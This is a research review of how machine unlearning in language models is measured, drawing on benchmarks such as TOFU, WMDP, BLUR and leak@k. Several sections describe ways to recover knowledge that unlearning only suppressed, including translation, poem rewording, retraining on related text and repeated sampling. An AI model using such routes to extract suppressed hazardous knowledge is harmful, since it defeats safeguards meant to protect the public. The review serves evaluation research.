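Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that unlearning pretrained facts must damage other knowledge. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the pretrained model, $s_{\text{target}}$ a score for the knowledge to remove, and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ a score for the knowledge to keep. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$.

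If the unwanted facts came from fine-tuning, restoring $\theta_0$ removes them at no cost, since that model never had them. If they came from pretraining, the score has to fall by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, and any successful unlearned model near $\theta_0$ loses some of the knowledge to keep. If $C$ is the resulting drop in $s_{\text{heldout}}$, then

$$C \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, d_{\min}^2 - \varepsilon_0\, d_{\min} \;>\; 0$$

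Here $d_{\min} = \gamma/K$ is the shortest move of the weights that could lower the target score far enough. The proof needs three assumptions, which also explain the constants:

1. The target score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. A fall of $\gamma$ therefore requires a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
2. The pretrained model is close to its best on the knowledge to keep, so that a small move of length $d$ could improve that score by at most about $\varepsilon_0 d$.
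3. Every move of length $d$, in whatever direction, also carries a penalty on the kept knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$.

The proof also requires $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$, so that the penalty outweighs any possible gain. For example, with $K = 2$, $\mu = 1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$ and a required fall of 0.4, the net penalty is at least 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. If the required fall doubles to 0.8, the minimum net penalty rises sixfold, to 0.06.

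Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong. It nearly assumes the conclusion, because it rules out any change to the weights that leaves the other knowledge unchanged. Real models may allow many such changes. Yu, He and colleagues point out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, its weights can move in many directions with negligible effect on its predictions.

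The claim about fine-tuned facts is also limited because it measures the damage from unlearning relative to the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't count the loss of anything useful learned in the same run. On TOFU, restoring that earlier model would remove the facts about all 200 authors, including those that the unlearned model is supposed to remember. The claim explains why a separate batch of new facts can be easy to remove, but a benchmark may require the harder task of removing some facts while keeping others from the same batch.

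### Changing only whether the facts are invented

In all the comparisons so far, the real facts came from pretraining and the invented ones from fine-tuning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, used fine-tuning for both. They studied what happens to a model's old facts when it learns new ones without reminders of the old ones, which is a different question from unlearning.

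They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on one of two collections. The first described invented people and randomly assigned them real companies, cities, countries and languages. The second described real products and their manufacturers, using only products whose manufacturer the model couldn't already name. In both cases, recall of old facts rose slightly and then collapsed. With the real products, it never recovered. With the invented people, it recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the old ones never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

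Palit and colleagues argue that early training pushes the model's internal states for all facts in one shared direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing them. An invented name gives no clue to its answer, so the model eventually has to learn each new fact separately, and the shared push becomes a hindrance and fades. A type of product does give a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the push stays useful and the old facts stay hidden. To test this, they removed the single largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

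The experiment shows that two sets of facts added in the same way can affect a model's existing knowledge very differently. Under this explanation, the effect depends on whether the answers are predictable, not on whether the facts are true. TOFU's fictional writers may fall somewhere in between, since a name such as Carmen Montenegro makes her birthplace easier to guess. Palit and colleagues caution that they studied only one pretrained model and that their two sets of facts differ in other ways. They also measured how well the old facts survived, not how easily an unlearning method could remove the new ones.

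### How often the model has read the fact

A real fact that a model can recall after pretraining has usually appeared many times in its training data. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether repetition makes a fact harder to remove. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one group ten times as often as the rest. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, so that the models would learn how to answer questions about the others.

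Krishnan and colleagues then used questions and answers to make models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced scores on the questions to below 20% for both rare and frequent biographies. But when the model had to continue a biography from its opening, it retained about 20 percentage points more of the employers from frequent biographies than from rare ones. Larger models kept even more of the biographies while failing the same questions. Training models to answer "I don't know" barely affected the biographies, with accuracy never falling below 98%.

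Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and compared groups whose typical counts differed by at least a factor of 100. For a similar loss of general usefulness, the methods removed rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. Famous capitals differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so the experiment with invented biographies is better evidence that repetition is the cause. However, the frequent biographies in that experiment also had a greater number of different wordings, as well as more copies.

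The timing of the repetition matters too. Wei and colleagues trained models with the inserted passages in only one quarter of pretraining. By the end, the models had no measurable memory of passages from the first quarter, but they had memorised passages from the last quarter better than ones spread over the whole run. So pretraining doesn't necessarily make a fact durable, and the facts that an evaluator finds in a finished model are those that appeared late or kept reappearing.

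Wording also affects what a model learns. Wei and colleagues trained another model on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter version was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying personal details from the name alone. TOFU's original procedure repeats each answer in a single wording, so it may produce narrower memory than training on web text does.

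### Three possible explanations

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are therefore easy to reverse. Their birthday results fit this quite well. GradDiff and training on wrong answers act directly on the answers that fine-tuning taught, and seem to have removed them. RMU disrupts the model's activations without undoing the earlier training, and the birthdays remained in the model.

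However, recent changes are not always the easiest to reverse. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models in four stages (following instructions, facts about TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests), put the refusals in each of the four possible positions, and then tried to make the models unlearn them. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method they reported, unlearning was slower when the refusals came last than when they came first. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 2.9 when the refusals came last and by 14.9 when they came first.

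This result counts against the simple idea that whatever a model learned most recently is the easiest to remove, but it doesn't refute Deeb and Roger. Refusing is a general habit rather than a fact, and Yu and colleagues measured how quickly its probability fell, not whether any information remained. All four stages were also fine-tuning, so the experiment had no equivalent of pretraining.

Repetition has the best causal evidence because Krishnan and colleagues varied it deliberately, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Major events of the 20th century must appear on the web far more often than the details of a particular hacking tool, yet Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on both.

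The third explanation is entanglement. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model how a person is related to many other things, which makes it difficult to remove only that person. This is plausible for celebrities, but damage to other knowledge isn't proof of it. In Behemoth's basic version, the facts are independent of one another, yet making the model forget one relationship for all subjects lowered its accuracy on the rest to between 70% and 80%. Facts can evidently share weights without having any connection in meaning. (The edit was also very large, since it changed a sixth of everything the model knew.)

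The three explanations are compatible, and real facts probably differ from TOFU's in all three ways. The evidence suggests that how a model learned a fact affects unlearning more than whether the fact is true. Krishnan and colleagues' biographies were as fictional as TOFU's author profiles, but models that learned them from scratch kept much of the information after unlearning made them fail the questions. None of these studies applied the same unlearning method and recovery test to both invented and real facts, each learned in both fine-tuning and pretraining, so how much each difference contributes is still unknown.

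### From methods to metrics

Most of this evidence shows that unlearning methods that succeed on fine-tuned facts often don't succeed on pretrained ones. This also affects metrics, because what a low score means depends on how often methods hide facts instead of removing them.

A metric may give the same low score whether a model has lost a fact or is only hiding it. Suppose 100 unlearned models get low scores on a benchmark with fine-tuned facts, and 80 of them have lost the facts. Concluding from a low score that the knowledge is gone will be right 80% of the time. On a benchmark with pretrained facts, perhaps only 10 of 100 low-scoring models have lost them, so the same conclusion will be right 10% of the time, even though the metric works the same way on both benchmarks.

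Comparing models that learned the facts with models that never did can't reveal this problem, because neither group has hidden knowledge. Dorna and colleagues' relearning test checks for hidden knowledge, but only in models that learned about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. A metric could do well on both tests even if it has hardly been tested on the kind of hidden knowledge that Deeb and Roger found with WMDP questions.

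A model's training history can change what a score means even when the facts and the unlearning method are the same. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answers, along with refusals, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one wording. In four cases, only that wording became less likely, and in the other two, both did. Testing only the unlearned wording would have shown success in all six cases.

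Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, and the same advice applies to metrics. Fine-tuned facts can still be useful if the evaluator includes models in which the facts are hidden but recoverable. RMU left the birthdays recoverable, while two other methods apparently removed them, so a good metric should show clearly more remaining knowledge in the RMU model than in the other two, even before any retraining.

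## When the facts to forget are connected to the facts to keep

Deeb and Roger chose facts such that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. Most real knowledge is more connected, so an evaluator checking whether a model has lost a fact also has to consider related facts.

### Why benchmarks keep the two sets apart

Suppose a model has to forget that a singer was born in Iceland, but should still know that she is an Icelandic citizen and that her native language is Icelandic. After unlearning, it answers "I don't know" when asked for her country of birth and gets the other two questions right, so its scores on the forget set and the retain set are both perfect. But anyone who asks about her citizenship and native language can guess where she was born, because few people outside Iceland grow up speaking Icelandic. To prevent this, the unlearning method would have to make the model forget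 her citizenship or her native language as well, which would lower its score on the retain set.

Benchmark designers avoid the problem by choosing largely unrelated forget and retain sets, so that it is clear which answers should get worse. TOFU divides its facts by invented author, and apart from some accidental regularities, one author's life reveals nothing about another's. WMDP uses hazardous biology and computer security as the material to forget, and tests what the model retains with MMLU, a general exam. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024, revised 2025), Thaker, Hu and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods with separate forget and retain questions.

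Even WMDP doesn't fully separate the facts to forget from the facts to keep. MMLU has a section on virology, and RMU lowered accuracy on it from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. This drop counts as damage under the benchmark, but a model that had really lost the dangerous parts of virology might well do worse in a virology exam. Some questions don't belong in either set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon.

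A clean split also lets a developer score well by sorting questions instead of removing knowledge. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter for TOFU that searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forget question on the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% on the largest, without affecting any retain questions, but it removed no knowledge from the model. An early version of ECO, a published method that trains a classifier to recognise forget questions, did something similar by accident on WMDP. The scoring program puts a line naming the subject above each question, and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which is common in MMLU's subject names. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

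### Small changes to TOFU and WMDP

Thaker and colleagues then tested what happens when one question involves both sets. They used only coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject and excluded deliberate attacks.

Each modified TOFU prompt joins two existing questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to remember. One pair asks for the name of an author born in Astana, whom the model should have forgotten, and of another born in Accra, whom it should still know. A retain model made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals answered the whole prompt with "I'm not sure I can help with that", while a model using ECO gave both correct names. Across the paired questions, both methods had much lower ROUGE scores on the retain half than when the same question was asked alone. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed,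 although they were lower to begin with.

For WMDP, they changed the retain questions by replacing one randomly chosen wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to forget. They excluded questions with "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because one wrong answer was now easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% over all of MMLU. These must be percentage points, since the paper describes the results as near random. The model's MMLU score therefore fell from about 57% to about 29%. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than chance in every subject they tested.

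The test is somewhat artificial, since few people would offer a virus as an answer to a chemistry question. But the original model did well on it, so the unlearning must have caused the failure. The ordinary MMLU score, which showed almost no loss, was accurate for the exam as written but a poor guide to how the model would perform when a forbidden topic came up in passing.

### A benchmark with the overlap built in

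Several of the same researchers turned these experiments into a benchmark, BLUR, which covers TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and *Who's Harry Potter*, a 2023 benchmark on forgetting the Harry Potter novels. BLUR has three parts: paired questions, multiple-choice questions with forbidden terms among the wrong answers, and retraining texts that vary in how closely they relate to the forget set. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues rewrote the biology and chemistry questions as open-ended questions and paired them with questions from a set of 713 on seven university subjects.

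They scored each answer to a retain question by how much of the original model's answer it reproduced (ROUGE-L recall), first when the question stood alone and then when it followed a forget question:

| Method | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
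| NPO with penalty | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

The penalty discourages the model from changing its behaviour on the retain set. Every score fell by at least half, and on WMDP the scores fell to between a third and a sixth of their former level. The ranking changed much less. The order of the five methods stayed the same on RWKU, and SCRUB and gradient ascent with the penalty remained first and second on WMDP. The ordinary retain score would therefore have been a fair guide for choosing between these methods, but it greatly overstated how useful the model would be on mixed questions.

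Unlearning probably didn't cause all of the drop. The original model also changes its wording when it has two questions to answer. In one of BLUR's examples, it explains Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and quite differently after a question about norovirus. ROUGE would give the second explanation a lower score for not matching the first. A fair estimate of unlearning's effect would subtract the original model's own drop, but the main comparison gives no score for that model on paired questions.

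The multiple-choice test did change the ranking, moving RMU from ahead of gradient ascent, both versions of NPO and SCRUB to behind all four. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while theirs changed by less than two percentage points. RMU's 11.3-point drop was much smaller than the 28 points that Thaker and colleagues found. They always inserted the same very frequent term, whereas the terms in BLUR come from a long list, so the size of the effect seems to depend on which term is inserted.

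Connections to the forget set also matter in later training. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the model's answers to forget questions had an overlap of 0.12 with the original model's answers. Retraining on text loosely related to the forget set, but without any of the answers, raised the overlap to 0.31, compared with 0.17 for general college biology and 0.15 for meaningless placeholder text.

### Rebuilding a fact from its neighbours

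In the Icelandic example, the facts to keep are evidence for the fact to forget, whereas paired questions only put unrelated facts next to each other. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave an early definition of forgetting a fact that other facts support. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts the model knew before unlearning, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\mathcal{R}$ a list of logical rules, such as "two people with the same father are siblings". The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ only if nobody can derive $k$ from the remaining facts, $\mathcal{K} \setminus U$, using the rules in $\mathcal{R}$. If the model has lost $k$ itself but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning was superficial.

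This works for family trees, but it would miss the singer. Her nationality and language don't logically imply where she was born; they only make one answer very likely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judgement of how strongly the remaining facts support the missing one. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph in which each link is a fact, such as "company A owns building B", with a level of confidence attached. For each target fact, the test has three steps:

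1. Take candidate facts from the surrounding part of YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts based largely on Wikipedia, and ask the unlearned model whether each is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as options.
2. Keep the facts to which it answers "Yes" with enough confidence, and assemble chains of up to three facts that lead from the subject of the target fact to its object.
3. Give these facts to a stronger model (OpenAI's o4-mini), tell it to use nothing else, and have it rate from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the target.

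If $f$ is the rating before unlearning and $f'$ the rating afterwards, the score is the average over all target facts of

$$\frac{f - f'}{f}$$

A score of 1 means that the judge can no longer infer any of the facts, and 0 means that unlearning made no difference. For the direct score, the same judge sees only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. If both ratings start at 5, and unlearning lowers them to 1 for the fact alone and 3 for the fact with its neighbours, the direct score is 0.8 and the graph score is 0.4.

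Wei, Niu and colleagues had each of two models unlearn 200 facts. They used five methods, updated either all the weights or small additions to them (LoRA), and presented the facts either as sentences or as questions. This makes 40 combinations, and the graph score was lower than the direct score in every one. It was usually at least 20% lower, and in more than half of the cases over 30% lower. Percentages exaggerate the difference where a method had barely worked, since a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. Averaged over all 40 combinations, the direct score is about 0.34 and the graph score about 0.24. Five of the combinations show the range:

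| Model and method | Direct score | Graph score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB, sentences, LoRA | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, questions, LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB, questions, all weights | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+, sentences, all weights | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCRUB, questions, all weights | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

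The last column covers facts near the target that are not part of the chains and should have stayed the same. In the bottom row the two scores nearly agree, but unlearning had also changed about two fifths of those nearby answers. A method can get a good graph score by wrecking everything in the area, so the score means little without a measure of local damage. (The third row shows that heavy damage doesn't always close the gap.)

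The gap's significance depends on the judge. One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low to count as knowledge, but it still linked the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. This is a reasonable guess, but the two facts hardly prove it. Wei, Niu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The researchers also read the judge's explanations and found no use of outside knowledge, although a model that has already learned who designed a building may overrate weak evidence for it.

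The search for chains could bias the score in the other direction, because the judge can't use a connection that nobody found. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched the model's internal states as well as its written answers, and found many chains that didn't show up in the answers alone. The true gap could be larger than the 2025 figures suggest.

Neither study varies whether the model has learned the neighbouring facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *UIPE*, using 12 invented people. They taught Llama-2-7B ten attributes of each person, with or without a second set of related facts, then used gradient ascent to remove the first set. The model forgot the first set less well when it had also learned the related facts, but forgetting improved when they removed both sets. They conclude that the model uses the related facts to reconstruct the missing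 ones, as a person might infer that a patient has diabetes from his insulin injections. This is possible, but there is also a simpler explanation. Two questions about the same attribute give the model extra practice on much the same content, which could make that content harder to remove even if the model infers nothing.

If neighbouring facts give the target away, some of them must be removed too. Wang, Niu and colleagues try to remove as few as possible. In the Harry Potter novels, a model could infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings from the fact that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Suppose its confidence in the two facts about Arthur is 0.9 and 0.8, and in the two about Molly 0.95 and 0.7. Removing the less certain fact from each pair is enough to block both inferences. The confidences of the removed facts add up to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, compared with 3.35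 for all four. In the researchers' experiments, this selection gave much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, and did less harm than removing every supporting fact. But on a benchmark with those parentage facts in its retain set, removing only the target would rank higher. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark built from public knowledge graphs, handles this by measuring whether the target leaks through chains of facts and requiring the model to keep only the neighbours that don't bear on it.

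### When a retain model could make the same inference

One could argue that this inference is not a failure of unlearning. A model retrained from scratch without any statement of the singer's birthplace could still guess it from her nationality and language. If the aim is to match such a retain model, an unlearned model that makes the same guess is behaving correctly.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, measured how much a retrained model can infer. They used knowledge-graph embeddings, small models that represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and rank possible facts by plausibility. These models take little compute to retrain. They removed a random 10% of the training facts from a standard collection and scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct answer counts 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, and so on. One type of model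 scored 0.273 on the removed facts when it had trained on them and 0.221 when it had not, so even perfect unlearning left about four fifths of the score. A test that required a score of zero would fail the retrained model. Fazel and colleagues also count a score below the retrained model's as an error, which they call over-forgetting.

The objection is therefore right about privacy requests in which someone asks a developer to remove the influence of particular data. The proper measure there is how much easier the fact is to infer from the unlearned model than from a retain model:

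$$f(G_{\text{unlearned}}, e) - f(G_{\text{retain}}, e)$$

Here $e$ is the target fact, $G$ is the set of supporting facts that the evaluator finds in each model, and $f$ is the judge's rating. If the unlearned model gets a 4 for the singer's birthplace, the unlearning worked if the retain model also gets a 4, but if the retain model gets a 1, the unlearned model still has some of the information it was supposed to forget. Wei, Niu and colleagues studied facts from pretraining and had no retain model, so their results can't show which of these cases applies. If a retain model would have reached a graph score of only 0.60, then the 0.585 for NPO in the table above is close to the best possible result. If the singer wants nobody to be able to find out where she was born, matching a retain model won't help her unless the forget set also includes her nationality or her language.

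The objection doesn't apply to the failures on paired questions. A retain model answers the half it knows, as Thaker and colleagues' did, so an unlearned model that refuses both halves also fails when judged against a retain model.

The objection fails for hazardous knowledge, since a retain model that can work out the answer is itself unsafe. The test then needs a fixed limit on how easily the answer can be inferred, regardless of what a retain model would do. Wei, Niu and colleagues define unlearning this way, requiring $f(G_{\text{unlearned}}, e) \le \gamma$ for a chosen limit $\gamma$. This suits WMDP, which has no retain model. Meeting the limit may remove a lot of useful knowledge, since the supporting facts for a dangerous technique include plenty of ordinary biology and medicine, and Chew and colleagues argue that removing pretrained knowledge always means losing some of the rest.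 Like the Unlearning Depth Score, the present method would also work poorly on laboratory procedures, which don't break down easily into short facts.

Even with a fixed limit, it matters who does the inferring. If every supporting fact is in a standard textbook, an expert can combine them without the model, so removing them from the model doesn't protect anyone from that expert. The danger is that the model will combine them for someone who couldn't. The graph score is based on the inferences of a separate, more capable judge, so it measures what a good reasoner could conclude from the model's facts. An evaluator would still have to test whether the unlearned model reaches the conclusion by itself.

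## How question format and recovery tests change the verdict

A model that can't produce the right answer to an open question may still recognise it in a multiple-choice one. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried an unlearning method that directly lowers the model's score for the right answer. The model largely stopped producing the hazardous answers but could still pick them out of four options, which is the ability WMDP measures. They consider recognition much less harmful than production, which is reasonable, since whoever asks a multiple-choice question has to supply the right answer among the options.

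### What the options give away

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They then showed three large models the four options without the question, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Leaked answers are unlikely to be the main reason, because the training data for the highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

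All three models chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been correct on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust. They also made Verified Cloze, a set of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. They left out 197 questions that need the full list of options, such as those with "all of the above". The option with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length as in TOFU, counts as its choice.

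| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Random guessing gives 25% in every column. Llama's lead over guessing shrinks from 47 points on the full benchmark to 21 on the cloze questions. Gemma is 8 points ahead of the last model on the full benchmark and level with it on the cloze questions, so the format can also change how two models compare. Part of the drop occurs because answering without comparing the options is harder, even for a model that knows the subject, so shortcuts don't explain all of it.

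The filter probably removes some good questions too, because a model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may have worked out what it was. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning on MMLU and found that they had guessed the missing question in 77% of successes but only 13% of failures. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. Only the first strategy bypasses what the question is meant to test. One of the 405 biology questions asks why mice exposed to one strain of flu are partly protected against another. The options name both strains and several immune responses, so a model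 that knows immunology might well reconstruct the question.

Still, the 405 shortcut questions are easier for a model that lacks the knowledge they test. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained one model on data from which they had removed most text about biological threats, and it scored 49% on those questions and 35% on the others.

The usual target for unlearning on WMDP, a score of 25%, therefore looks wrong. Li and colleagues' unlearned model scored 29.3% on the biology questions, 17 points below what it would have scored by always picking the longest option. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts would probably still respond to some of these cues, so a score near 25% suggests that the method also disrupted how the model handles questions on the subject.

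### Rephrased questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran an early test of whether changing the wording of a prompt changes an unlearned model's answers. They applied RMU and LLMU, a version of gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They then translated the questions, replaced technical terms, rewrote the questions as poems, or added five answered questions on another subject before them. In the most striking case, accuracy rose by 1,750%.

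Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. It could fall below that level because the scoring counted any reply other than one of the four letters as wrong, and Doshi and Stickland had chosen unlearned models that scored below 20%. They also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Dividing overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions it answered.

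| Llama 3 8B after LLMU | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, original wording | 1.0% | 51.4% | 2% |
| Security, translated | 17.8% | 46.8% | 38% |
| Biology, original wording | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Biology, translated | 37.4% | 48.6% | 77% |

Translation made the model answer far more often, but no more accurately. Unlearning had mostly stopped it from choosing a letter, and plain accuracy can't distinguish that failure to choose from ignorance. The biology result is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it appears, because 48.6% is only slightly above the longest-option rule's score on the full set.

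No rewording of the questions got useful answers from Llama 3 after RMU. Doshi and Stickland treated this as success on the prompting tests, but their later retraining experiment contradicted that conclusion.

### Asking the same question many times

Benchmarks usually have the model write its single most probable answer, choosing the likeliest token at every step. Deployed chatbots often sample instead, so an answer that unlearning has made unlikely may still turn up occasionally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten fact it reveals, and define leak@k as the expected highest score among $k$ answers:

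$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right]$$

If each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is

$$1 - 0.98^{128} \approx 0.92$$

Leak@128 depends on how the leaks are spread over the questions. If every question has a 2% chance of a leak per answer, leak@128 is about 92%. If 2% of the questions always leak and the others never do, leak@128 is 2%. A test that collects one answer per question gives about 2% in both cases.

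To estimate the metric, Reisizadeh and colleagues generate $n = 200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain at least one leak:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 leaks in 200 answers and $k = 10$, this is 18.7%. It is steadier than drawing ten answers once and checking them.

On TOFU, they used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and counted an answer as a leak if it implied the reference answer. With the least restrictive sampling settings, Llama 3.2 1B had these scores:

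| Model | 1 answer | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.288 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retain model, which never trained on the forgotten authors, also scores 0.622 with 128 answers. Given enough attempts, a model can guess a genre or the answer to a yes/no question. NPO scores 0.745 and GradDiff 0.835, which are only 0.123 and 0.213 above the retain model. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO unrelated to the BLUR benchmark, scores below the retain model at every number of answers tested, so this test gives no evidence that BLUR-NPO leaks anything.

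RULE, the paper's own method, collects the model's leaking answers during unlearning and adds them to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 means the model gives the right answer much less often than a retain model, which never learned it. RULE therefore suppresses the answer well but matches the retain model poorly.

Sampling more answers doesn't always make a better test. The gap between the model trained on all authors and the retain model grows from 0.119 with one answer to 0.283 with 32, then shrinks to 0.264 with 128 because the retain model gets more questions right by guessing. The number of answers can also change the ranking: LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO up to 64 answers but more at 128.

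On MUSE's news articles, with answers scored by ROUGE, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, and BLUR-NPO's rose from 0.12 to 0.79. Guessing can affect these results too. One question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669, and the retain model, which had not been trained on the article, produced it in at least one of 64 attempts. Leak@k uses the most revealing answer, which is found by comparing every answer with the truth. A real user wouldn't know the truth, so someone who got dozens of different bus numbers would learn little from them. A long passage copied from a news article is a more serious leak, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by luck.

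On WMDP, the RMU model's score rose as more answers were sampled per question, both on multiple-choice questions and in free text graded by another language model. The free-text result is more useful, because random guessing on a four-option question has a 94% chance of including the right letter within ten attempts. The NPO model stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice questions however many answers were sampled. When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it over 90% of the time, and its free-text answers were gibberish.

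Sampling settings also had a large effect. Top-p sampling limits each token choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. When p was low, sampling 128 answers to each TOFU question leaked little more than sampling one. Two evaluators could therefore both report leak@128 for the same model and reach opposite conclusions if they used different values of p.

### Models that work as agents

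A model that works as an agent writes out its reasoning, searches for information and calls tools before it answers, so a fact can come out in several places. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks six: the reasoning, the instructions sent to tools, those instructions together with the results, any retrieved passages, the final answer, and a summary requested afterwards. It counts a leak if the fact appears in any of them.

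The experiments use the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people. Each experiment stores the facts about the people to be forgotten in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of texts, or a database. When the facts were in the prompt, the texts or the database, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE found no leaks, but the agent revealed the facts on 22% to 86% of the questions.

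The older metrics correctly indicate that the weights don't contain the facts, but changing the weights can't delete a database record. A result about a model doesn't cover the whole product, so a company that has to honour a deletion request needs to check the product.

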